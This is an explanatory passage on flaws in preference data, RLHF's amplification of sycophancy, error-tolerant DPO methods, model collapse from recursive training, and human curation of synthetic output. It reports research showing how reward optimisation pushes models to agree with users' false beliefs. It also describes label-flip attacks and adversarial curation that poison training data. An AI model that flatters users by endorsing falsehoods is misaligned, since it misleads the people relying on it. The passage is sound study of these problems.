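It is harder to find out which kind of error real ratings contain. In *Position*, a paper on whether ratings reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how people scored the same or similar text more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. When two prompts meant the same thing, a person's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

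In the PluriHarms dataset, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the prompts. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings might therefore learn a more permissive standard than one trained only on ratings from consistent raters.

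This does not show that the consistent raters were right. People who rate nearly everything at 100 are automatically consistent. Random errors could also explain part of the difference, because someone who would normally rate a prompt at 95 has far more room to err downwards than upwards. Removing any group of raters would also change some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve one.

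Wu's experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice, also raises doubts about how stable ratings are. Participants did not object to 91% of the swaps, but the reasons they wrote fitted their original choice in 34.5% of the swapped trials and the swapped answer in 21%. Most of the other reasons were too vague to match to either. Many participants seem to have remembered something of their original preference, even though they did not object.

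The participants' choices agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time. This figure is more relevant than the 91%, which is not an error rate for preference data because developers do not secretly swap raters' choices. Some of the disagreement with the labels may reflect differences in taste, but it leaves many comparisons close enough for a small bias to change the result.

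### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

A reward model that slightly favours a bad kind of answer can produce a chatbot that gives such answers most of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. Their argument also applies to other traits that a reward model scores too highly, such as polish.

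In the idealised version of reinforcement learning that Shapira and colleagues analysed, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × score) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the developer optimises, and it is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is smaller. Suppose that every answer agreeing with a user's false belief scores g points higher than every answer correcting it. Then:

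new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(β × g)

If 62% of raters prefer the agreeing answers, g is about 0.5. Suppose the model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time before reinforcement learning (odds of 0.25). After training, it will agree 29% of the time if β is 1, 65% if β is 4, and 93% if β is 8, even though only 62% of raters preferred the agreeing answers.

In practice, scores vary within each group of answers. The multiplier is then the average of exp(β × score) over the agreeing answers divided by the same average over the correcting ones, and sycophancy rises exactly when this ratio is above 1. If β is small, comparing the two groups' average scores is enough to tell whether sycophancy rises. If β is large, the highest scores mostly determine the ratio, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections score better on average. The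 multiplier has no effect if the starting model never agrees with the false belief.

Shapira and colleagues also asked when raters' choices produce such a gap. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the choices, the agreeing answers get the higher average score whenever the log odds in their favour are positive when averaged over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer. A mild lean towards agreement in most pairs is not enough, because near-unanimous rejection of a few bad answers can outweigh it. For example, if 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs but only 5% do in a tenth, the average log odds are about -0.11, and the correcting answers score higher on average.

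To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts.

The researchers next had a reward model pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. As the sets grew, the chosen answers agreed with the mistake more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This matches the theory, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the researchers had already sorted the prompts by which side the reward model favoured. They also did not trace the reward models' preferences back to the raters' choices, so the experiment does not show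 that biased raters caused those preferences.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at its starting rate. In the example above, it would be 0.5, the size of the gap. They prove that, of all corrections that prevent an increase in sycophancy, this one changes the trained model the least. They did not test it, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

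The correction requires a program that recognises when an answer agrees with a false belief, and training may exploit that program's mistakes just as it exploits the reward model's. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, so if raters and developers all believe the same myth from the web, nobody will penalise answers that repeat it.

### Training methods that tolerate errors

Researchers have developed several methods for training models on preference data that contain wrong labels. Many are versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. The methods differ mainly in their assumptions about the errors.

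Chowdhury and colleagues' Robust DPO assumes that every label has the same chance e of being wrong, and that the developer knows or can estimate e. Ordinary DPO penalises the model for giving a low probability to the recorded choice. Robust DPO multiplies this penalty by (1 - e)/(1 - 2e), then subtracts e/(1 - 2e) times the penalty for the opposite choice. If e is 0.2, the two multipliers are 1.33 and 0.33.

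Suppose answer A should have won in ten records, but two of them wrongly name B. The total weight on the penalty for the choice of A is then 8 × 1.33 - 2 × 0.33 = 10, and the total weight on the penalty for the choice of B is 2 × 1.33 - 8 × 0.33 = 0. The model therefore learns as if all ten records had named A.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO, which corrects for wrong labels, on a model that writes positive film reviews, after reversing 40% of the labels at random. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88 for positive sentiment, and robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO with clean labels. The same correction works for reward models. But the errors in this test were random reversals, which are exactly the kind the method assumes.

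Other methods look for individual records that seem wrong. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) add a correction term to each record and penalise these terms so that most stay at zero. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a simpler approach, which trains the reward model only on the share of comparisons that it fits best.

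Bukharin and colleagues' method can handle even deliberate errors if they are rare. Its mathematical guarantee requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. If the same raters keep making the same mistake, ten times as much data will contain ten times as many errors, and the guarantee no longer applies.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each record a weight between 0 and 1. At 1, training uses the label as given; at one half, it ignores the record; and at 0, it reverses the choice. The weight stays at 1 unless the partly trained model's ranking clearly contradicts the label. The researchers reversed 30% of the labels in a preference dataset at random, then trained a small language model on the altered data, once with the weighted method and once with ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO). A reward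 model compared each version's answers with those of a model trained on the original labels with ordinary DPO. The weighted version won 55.1% of its comparisons, and the ordinary DPO version won 34.5%.

Repairing labels explains only part of this success. The weighted method also won 52.8% of the comparisons when the researchers had reversed no labels, and at most half of the records it marked as suspicious had reversed labels. Luo and colleagues show that nobody can reliably identify a wrong label from a single rating when the answers are close. If the answers' true scores differ by 1.39, one in five careful raters sincerely prefers the lower-scoring answer. Someone who knew the true scores and thought a label was as likely to be reversed as not would still misjudge whether it was reversed 20% of the time.

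### Why shared errors defeat these methods

A method that searches for odd records works when the errors disagree with most of the data, but shared errors agree with one another. If half of the ratings come from the biased source in the earlier example, only 45% of all ratings favour the true answer, so the careful raters' votes look odd. Discarding or reversing unusual records could then remove the labels that would have corrected the model.

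Assuming a uniform error rate can also make the estimate worse. If the developer believes that 20% of the labels are wrong at random, robust DPO in effect solves the random-error formula for p, which gives (0.45 - 0.2)/0.6, or about 0.42. This is further from the careful raters' preference of 0.7 than the uncorrected 0.45 was.

Luo and colleagues describe how their own weighted method can fail when labeling errors depend on some feature of the answers. The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit, which may already point in the wrong direction because of these errors. It then treats labels that agree with that direction as reliable and stays near it. In simulations with errors of this kind, the angle between the learned and true directions was 0.591 for ordinary DPO and 0.566 for the weighted method, compared with 0.153 for training on correct labels.

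A training method can do better if it uses information about where the errors occur. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate error rate for each record from features such as the length of the answers and how predictable their wording is. They reversed 40% of the labels in a dataset, chosen by such features rather than at random. A small model trained with their method predicted the correct choice in 70.8% of test records, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 47.7% for robust DPO.

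That test favoured their method, because answer length had helped determine the errors and the method could use length to predict them. Length may be a useful clue if raters lose concentration on long answers, but it would not identify the raters who had read a false article about a rare disease.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) deals with an attacker who reverses carefully chosen preference labels to steer the model. Its methods remove the preference pairs whose reversal would affect training the most, or give them less weight, which is a sensible defence when the attacker can change only a few labels. They may miss a mistake that many raters share, because it may be spread over thousands of ordinary records, none of which has much influence alone.

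If nearly all raters make the same mistake about a subject, no training method can distinguish them, from the ratings alone, from careful raters who prefer the same answer for good reasons. To detect the mistake, the developer needs outside evidence, such as questions whose answers experts have already checked.

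## What repeated training on model output does

Synthetic text can also harm a model without involving a rater. When each model learns from the output of earlier ones, losses of quality or variety can build up, a problem called model collapse. Researchers disagree about how serious it is, mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens to older data, but also because they define collapse differently.

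### A bell curve that narrows

The simplest example of repeated training on model output uses a bell curve as the model. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 adults and fits a bell curve to them. The curve has only two settings, its average and its variance, which measures how widely the heights are spread. The researcher draws 100 new heights from the fitted curve, discards the old ones, fits a second curve to the new heights, and keeps repeating these steps.

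The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the heights from their own average. It tends to come out slightly too low, because a sample's own average fits that sample a little better than the true average does. For a sample of n heights, the expected result is (n - 1)/n times the true variance, as Turgeman and Tirer note in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026). With 100 heights, each generation therefore keeps 99% of the previous variance on average:

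average variance after t generations = 0.99^t × original variance

That leaves 90% after 10 generations and about 37% after 100.

Rare cases disappear first. If the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value and the average has not changed, the share of heights more than one original standard deviation from the average has dropped from 32% to 10%. The share more than two away has dropped from 4.6% to 0.1%, and the share more than three away from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

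Dividing by n - 1 instead of n corrects the average variance, but a typical curve still narrows. Each fit is too wide or too narrow by chance, and these errors multiply, so a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the variance. After 100 generations with the corrected formula, a typical curve has about 36% of its original variance, while a few very wide curves keep the average at 100%. With the uncorrected formula, a typical curve has about 13%. The centre also drifts, because each generation starts from the previous one's slightly wrong mean.

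Facts in text can disappear in much the same way. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model is trained on 1,000 documents drawn at random. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none do, a second model trained only on the first model's output cannot learn about the disease either. A topic found in one document in ten is almost certain to appear in the first model's sample.

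### The experiment that drew attention to collapse

In the best-known study of the problem, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues describe an early and a late stage of collapse. In the early stage, a model loses information about rare cases (the tails of the distribution). In the late stage, its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

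They name three sources of error. The main one is sampling, which causes the losses in the examples above and would vanish if every generation had unlimited data. The second is a model too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next single curve can match the first one perfectly. The third is the learning procedure, which may settle on a poor fit even when the data are unlimited and a better fit exists. Each error can add to the others from one generation to the next.

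Shumailov and colleagues prove that the bell curve's variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 if the process continues forever with samples of a fixed size. They use the corrected variance formula, so the result does not depend on the 1% bias.

To test language models, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on this dataset and produced another, and so on for nine generations. The researchers measured each model's perplexity, or how badly it predicted real Wikipedia text.

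Fine-tuning OPT-125m on real Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without any of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. These models were worse than the first fine-tuned model, but they still predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. In a second version of the experiment, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, and performance degraded only slightly.

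More and more of the output was text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, which fits the loss of rare cases. But later generations also produced some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, for example, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The set-up probably made the narrowing worse. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing words at random, so unusual wording was less likely to appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues later found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models deteriorated faster with a setting that favours likely words.

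In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues reported similar problems with image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, that study compared three options: replacing real images with synthetic ones, adding synthetic images to a fixed set of real ones, and including new real images in every round. Whether and how fast quality declined depended on how much new real data each generation received.

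### Replacing old data or adding to it

The bell curve narrows because each generation learns only from the output of the one before, a setup researchers call "replacement." The web works differently, since old pages do not disappear whenever a developer trains a new model. New synthetic data are added to the old data, which is called "accumulation."

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two regimes in linear regression, which predicts a number from several inputs, such as a house's price from its size and age. The true prices follow a simple formula plus random noise. The first model learns from T real examples with d inputs each. It then produces new prices for the same houses, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those prices.

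If the noise has variance σ², the first model's expected squared error on new houses, leaving out the unpredictable noise in the prices themselves, is:

first error = σ² × d/(T - d - 1)

Under replacement, the error after n generations is n times the first error, a result that Gerstgrasser and colleagues take from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. Under accumulation, it is:

error after n generations = first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

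When each generation's data replaces the previous data, the new noise has its full effect and all the old errors remain. When the data accumulates instead, the tenth batch is a tenth of the total, so its noise shifts the model a tenth as much and adds a hundredth as much squared error. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645.

A third regime, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output but the dataset grows as fast as it would under accumulation, helps explain the difference. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

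| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| No limit | grows forever | grows forever | 1.645 |

More data slows the growth of the error, but only keeping the old data stops it.

These figures depend on the assumptions that every generation contributes the same number of examples, there are more examples than input variables, those variables are unrelated and equally spread, and nobody discards the real data. Assuming that no new real data is added is pessimistic. But the model is also assumed to have exactly the right form, so its errors come only from noise and not from being too simple. Language models may have errors that don't average out as well.

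Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models for several generations on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models' predictions got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed as good or improved when the output was added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the test shows how well models preserve a starting dataset but doesn't show how well they preserve the variety of human writing.

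The results for images were less reassuring. When the researchers trained a model on photographs of faces, its error rose slowly even when they added generated images to the real ones instead of replacing them. The faces produced by later generations still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

For the bell curve, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, worked out exactly how much variety survives accumulation. With n samples per generation, the average variance settles at this share of its original value:

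sin(π/√n)/(π/√n)

With 100 samples per generation, the curve keeps 98.4% of its original variance under accumulation. Under replacement, it falls to 37% after 100 generations and keeps narrowing. Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on answers to users' instructions. The models got worse under replacement but not under accumulation.

Full accumulation is also partly unrealistic, because it requires every developer to train on an ever-larger dataset. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a version in which all the data stay available but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Across five kinds of model, the error was higher than under accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

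Synthetic data can make a model worse even without causing model collapse. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned one Gemma model on many mixtures of real and synthetic answers. When they had 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,000 synthetic ones improved the model. When they had more, synthetic examples almost always made it worse, and removing them all sometimes helped more than doubling the real data did.

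### Stronger warnings

In a less dramatic kind of damage, additional data stop helping. Developers rely on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's error falls as its training data grow. *A Tale of Tails* (2024), by Dohmatob and colleagues, examines what happens to these patterns when synthetic data lack rare cases. For example, if synthetic articles never mention a rare disease, adding more of them will not teach a model about it. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues' summary of the paper, no amount of purely synthetic data restores the original scaling law, but enough real data can overcome the problem.

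Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, go further. They conclude that even 1% of synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their proof concerns regression on a mixture of real examples and synthetic ones whose labels follow a slightly different formula. With ever more data, the model settles between the two formulas, and its error approaches a floor:

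lowest possible error = p² × mismatch

Here p is the synthetic share of the data, and the mismatch is the error of a model trained on unlimited synthetic data alone. The floor disappears only if p or the mismatch shrinks to zero.

With 1% synthetic data, however, the floor is just one ten-thousandth of the mismatch. Suppose the mismatch is 1 and the ordinary error from limited data is 100 divided by the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the ordinary error is 0.01, so the floor of 0.0001 hardly matters. The two are equal at a million examples, and beyond that more data helps little. With 50% synthetic data, the floor is 0.25, and more data helps little beyond 400 examples.

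Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models can degrade more than small ones when the synthetic data are poor. Their theory predicts that this pattern can reverse once a model is very large relative to its dataset, though greater size never fully removes the degradation. They confirmed the main results with small GPT-2 models trained on children's stories.

This result is compatible with the finding that accumulation keeps errors small, because the two concern different situations. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, point out that strong model collapse involves no repeated training. The synthetic data come from one bad source, which stays equally bad however much data the developer collects. In the accumulation experiment, bigger batches produce better models, which produce better synthetic data. The web has features of both situations. Text that a chatbot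 wrote in 2023 keeps its mistakes for as long as it stays online, but newer models write much of the text being added.

Evidence from larger training runs suggests that the type of synthetic text matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of pretraining on synthetic data. Rephrased web text mixed with natural text did not make the models worse at the scales tested, but textbook-style synthetic text produced patterns like those that theories of model collapse predict. One plausible reason is that rephrasing preserves the content of a human original, while a textbook generated from scratch contains only what the model supplies.

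Barzilai and Shamir also show that accumulation does not protect every kind of model. Their positive result covers models that meet certain smoothness conditions, which roughly means that a small change in a model's settings causes only a small change in its output. They prove that these models stay close to the truth even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero, as long as each generation adds enough samples. The number of samples needed grows only slowly with the number of generations.

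In one constructed example, a model collapses in the second generation even though half of its training data is still real. The real data are numbers between 0 and 1. The first fitted model is almost perfect but has a tiny chance of producing a number between 2 and 3. In roughly one run in five, at least one such number appears among the synthetic samples. The second model can fit that stray number extremely well by placing a tall, narrow spike on it, which badly distorts the rest of the curve.

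Barzilai and Shamir call such constructions artificial and think that ordinary neural networks mostly meet their smoothness conditions, at least approximately. The example is therefore not a forecast for chatbots, but it does refute the claim that keeping the real data is always enough.

### How much real data is enough

Most of these studies start with one batch of real data and never add more. But people keep writing, so new crawls contain both human and synthetic text, which developers cannot fully separate. Turgeman and Tirer analysed this situation for the bell curve. In their analysis, each generation adds a new batch to the pool, some of it real and some from the current model, and the next model treats all the data alike.

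They prove that the fitted curve approaches the true one if any fixed share of each batch is real, even 1%. The real share may even shrink towards zero, as long as it does so slowly enough. What counts is how much new real data each batch adds relative to the whole pool:

contribution of a batch = real share of the batch × batch's share of the pool

The curve approaches the truth if and only if these contributions add up to infinity. If the batches are equal in size, batch t makes up roughly 1/t of the pool. When 5% of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.05 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which grows without limit. If the real share of each batch instead falls as 1/√t, the sum stays finite and some error always remains.

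But reaching the truth may take an impractical amount of data. The table shows how many times larger the pool must become to halve the squared error of the curve's average, according to Turgeman and Tirer's formula.

| Synthetic share of new data | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 60% | 2.4 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10^15 times |

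The change at 50% comes from two errors that shrink at different rates. Ordinary sampling error halves each time the pool doubles. The other error is inherited from the first model, and it persists because synthetic samples repeat it and only new real samples dilute it. When more than half of the new data are synthetic, this inherited error shrinks more slowly than sampling error and determines how fast the total error falls.

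The web is still below this threshold, with an estimated synthetic share of about 35% among newly published pages, and developers also filter what they collect. But the exact threshold was calculated for a bell curve fitted to its own output, so it may not apply to language models. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on small pictures with different shares of synthetic data. Whenever some of the new images were real, its quality improved from the starting point, but it improved more slowly when fewer were real. With a large synthetic share, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

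Turgeman and Tirer also calculated how much a perfect detector of synthetic data would help. With a million samples in the pool and 90–95% of new data synthetic, keeping only the real samples would reduce the squared error about a thousandfold. When synthetic data make up less than half of each batch, the benefit stays limited however large the pool becomes.

By contrast, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that adding a small, fixed share of real data is not enough. This may be compatible with Turgeman and Tirer's proof, since a small share that works only after an astronomical amount of training data would appear to fail in any real experiment.

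In two studies of diffusion models, the basis of most image generators, each generation learned from a mix of fresh real data and the previous generation's output. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model that received 90% fresh data in each round remained stable. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) found that truncation, a common approximation, is enough on its own to make a model drift from the real data over the generations. Unlike sampling error, this error is built into the method, so collecting more samples would not remove it.

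### Models that learn from one another

In most of this research, a model learns from its own earlier versions, but AI-generated web pages come from many different models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) and *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) study the more realistic case, in which models learn from other models' output. This also happens when developers deliberately train a small model on the answers of a larger one.

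In the bell curve example, suppose ten developers each generate 100 heights, and all ten fit their next curve to the combined 1,000. The average variance shrinks by only 0.1% per generation, so about 90% of it remains after 100 generations, compared with 37% for a developer working alone. But all ten end up with the same curve and the same errors, so nobody could find the errors by comparing the models.

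Real models differ more than these curves do. One model may have learned about a rare disease that another missed, and articles it generates could supply the missing information. If all the models shared a mistake, none of their articles would correct it, and each new model would be trained on several apparently independent sources that repeat it.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, which sometimes conflict even within a single paper.

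Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues had added synthetic faces to a fixed set of real ones. A standard measure of the difference between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation, then levelled off. Alemohammad's team called this collapse because quality had declined, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence that accumulating synthetic data alongside real data avoids collapse, because the decline had stopped.

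Shumailov and colleagues also used "collapse" in more than one way. They defined it as the loss of rare cases and, later, of any resemblance to the original data. But their proof about the bell curve also shows that the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the average drifts, not because the rare cases vanish. In an earlier version of the language experiment, the models' error rose at first and then settled at 12.5–50% above the first model's. That counts as collapse if the term means producing text that the original model never would, but not if it means an error that keeps growing.

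The table lists the eight definitions with what the evidence supports for each.

| What "collapse" means | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically | Possible under replacement; unlikely if real data stay, apart from artificial examples |
| Error is higher than with real data alone | Common, even if real data stay, but some mixtures do no harm or even help |
| Error grows without limit | Proved for simple models under replacement; accumulation prevents it in the same models |
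| Variety shrinks to zero | Proved for the bell curve under replacement; under accumulation the curve keeps most of its variance |
| More data help less than they should | Proved for regression when the synthetic data have a lasting error; mixed results in pretraining |
| Whole categories vanish or blend together | Seen in generated faces under replacement; unclear for large models that keep real data |
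| Rare cases vanish | Seen under replacement, and to some extent in faces under accumulation; the extent in large models is unknown |
| Models produce things that real data would never contain | Seen in the Wikipedia experiment; unclear whether accumulation prevents it |

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error, because developers keep their old data, collect more and get better at selecting it. They expect models to lose some rare cases, though they can't say how many or how fast, and they think scaling laws may change. Schaeffer and Kazdan also worked on the main studies in favour of accumulation, so this view comes from one side of the debate. But the stronger warnings don't contradict it, because they concern scaling laws and artificial models.

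They also argue that total collapse, in which a model can produce only one thing, is too far away to worry about. In a simple model of replacement, the number of generations before collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data. They estimate that, with around a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset.

That estimate is little reassurance about rare facts. A fact expected to appear once on average in a dataset has a 37% chance of being absent in the first generation, however large the dataset is. Under accumulation, the original page stays in the archive, but a developer who trains on a fixed-size sample may still miss it. If the archive doubles in size through the addition of synthetic pages that never mention the fact, the chance that the sample leaves it out rises from 37% to 61%. Shumailov and colleagues note that rare cases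 often concern marginalised groups, so a model could lose much of what it knows about them while its average error hardly changes.

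## How filtering and human selection change the outcome

In most studies of repeated training, each model learns from the unfiltered output of the previous one. On the web, people filter model output before it reaches a training set. Someone who asks a chatbot for a product description may reject two drafts and publish the third, and readers then decide which pages to share and link to. The synthetic text in a pretraining corpus therefore leans towards what people liked, so human judgement shapes pretraining data as well as preference data.

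The selection is easiest to see with images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how the image generator Midjourney makes four pictures for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public collection of Midjourney pictures, contains only the enlarged ones, so a model trained on it learns from the pictures users chose without seeing the ones they rejected.

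It is less clear how strong this selection is for text. The 18 connected sites that He and Govindan found had published over 290,000 posts, and probably no one read most of them before publication. Even so, search engines and readers influence which of these sites earn enough to keep going.

### Why selection resembles RLHF

Ferbach and colleagues study this kind of curation mathematically. In each round, a model produces several candidates and a person picks one. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to exp(reward), where the reward measures how much people like it. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The next model then trains only on the picks. If the person chooses from a very large number of candidates, the result is:

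new probability = old probability × exp(reward)/average of exp(reward)

This is the formula for idealised reinforcement learning with β, the strength of optimisation, equal to 1. Ten rounds of selection have the same effect as β equal to 10, even though nobody has fitted a reward model or recorded which candidates lost. A developer who runs RLHF can lower β if the model gets worse, but no one controls how many rounds of selection the web goes through.

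Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(reward) rises in every round until only the kinds of output people like most are left. The rise is larger when the candidates differ more in reward, so it slows as variety disappears. Outputs that tie for the highest reward all survive in their original proportions. But exact ties are probably rare, and outputs with a slightly lower reward still disappear, only more slowly. A gap of 0.05 takes ten times as many rounds to have the same effect as a gap of 0.5.

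The researchers tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and a program standing in for users kept 2,500 of them. When the program favoured airplanes, the generator eventually made almost nothing else. In another test, the program favoured any image that a classifier recognised with high confidence. This rule was not meant to favour any category, but the proportions became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. A seemingly neutral standard of quality can therefore eliminate whole kinds of content.

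Real curators have particular tastes too. LAION-Aesthetics, an image training set, includes synthetic images that a reward model selected. That model learned from ratings in another dataset, whose documentation warns that most of the raters came from rich Western countries.

### When people prefer the false pages

Suppose 10% of the pages a model writes on a subject are fluent but false, and people prefer them to the true ones by a reward gap of 0.5. About 62% of people would pick the false page in a direct comparison, perhaps because it is more polished. Each round of selection from many candidates multiplies the odds of a false page by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. After five rounds, the odds rise from 0.11 (1 to 9) to 1.35, so 58% of the pages are false.

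Choosing from fewer candidates slows this down, because a person who sees only two pages will often see two true ones. The table shows the share of false pages under Ferbach and colleagues' formula.

| Rounds of selection | Two candidates | Four candidates | Very many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| 5 | 26% | 40% | 58% |
| 10 | 53% | 82% | 94% |

These numbers assume that each model trains only on selected output from the previous one. Adding fresh human text changes the result considerably. If 10% of the human pages are also fluent and false, and each new model trains on a fixed mix of human pages and selected synthetic ones, the share of false pages in the training data eventually stops rising, even with very many candidates.

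| Synthetic share of each round's data | Where the share of false pages settles |
|---|---|
| 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 75% | 47% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% |

The increases in this table become steep at a synthetic share of about 61%. Above that share, selection multiplies a rare kind of false page faster than human text dilutes it, so even a very rare falsehood can become common. At the web's estimated share of 24%, the increase in this example is modest, from 10% to 12%. The danger is greater for subjects on which people write little and content farms write a lot.

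Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model trained partly on real data stays within a fixed distance of its starting point, but only for some mixtures of real and synthetic data. When people choose among four candidates, the synthetic share must be below 25%. This limit seems cautious, since their image generator also remained stable when a third of its data was synthetic. They also prove that the average of exp(reward) stays above its starting level in such mixtures, so real data limits the influence of people's tastes but doesn't remove it.

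The theory treats those tastes as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends it to preferences that change along with the model, and identifies drifting preferences and a loss of diversity as the main risks. In the example above, people who got used to polished falsehoods might like them more each round, so the share of false pages would grow faster. People might also get tired of them. If the gap shrank by 0.1 per round, from 0.5 to zero, that share would level off at 33%.

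Some people also select content for a purpose, such as promoting a product or a political view. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated malicious curators of CIFAR-10 images. Adding real images pulled the generator's output back towards the real data, but a limited number of them was not enough to defend against the attack.

### When a check makes synthetic data useful

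Selection can also improve a model, if the people or programs doing it can distinguish good output from bad. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 600 of them are correct. Of these programs, 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the faulty ones pass a set of tests. Keeping only the programs that pass leaves 570 correct and 40 faulty, so 93% are correct, up from 60%. A model trained on them would learn from better examples than the first model usually produced.

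As with popularity, each round of selection multiplies the odds. Here the tests multiply the odds that a program is correct by 9.5, because they pass 95% of the correct programs and 10% of the faulty ones. The improvement comes from information in the tests that the model did not reliably use when it wrote the programs. A filter that passes correct and faulty programs at the same rate leaves the odds unchanged, and one that passes persuasive errors more often than correct answers lowers them.

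Feng and colleagues studied such verification in 2024. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) cites their work among several ways to combine synthetic and natural data. Verification suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. It is much harder in history or medical advice, because the checker may rely on the same polluted sources as the writer.

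Even a perfect checker can make the data less varied. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If the checker keeps every correct solution and nothing else, hard problems will make up only a quarter of the new training data. The developer can restore the balance by having the model attempt each hard problem three times as often, but problems it never solves will still be missing.

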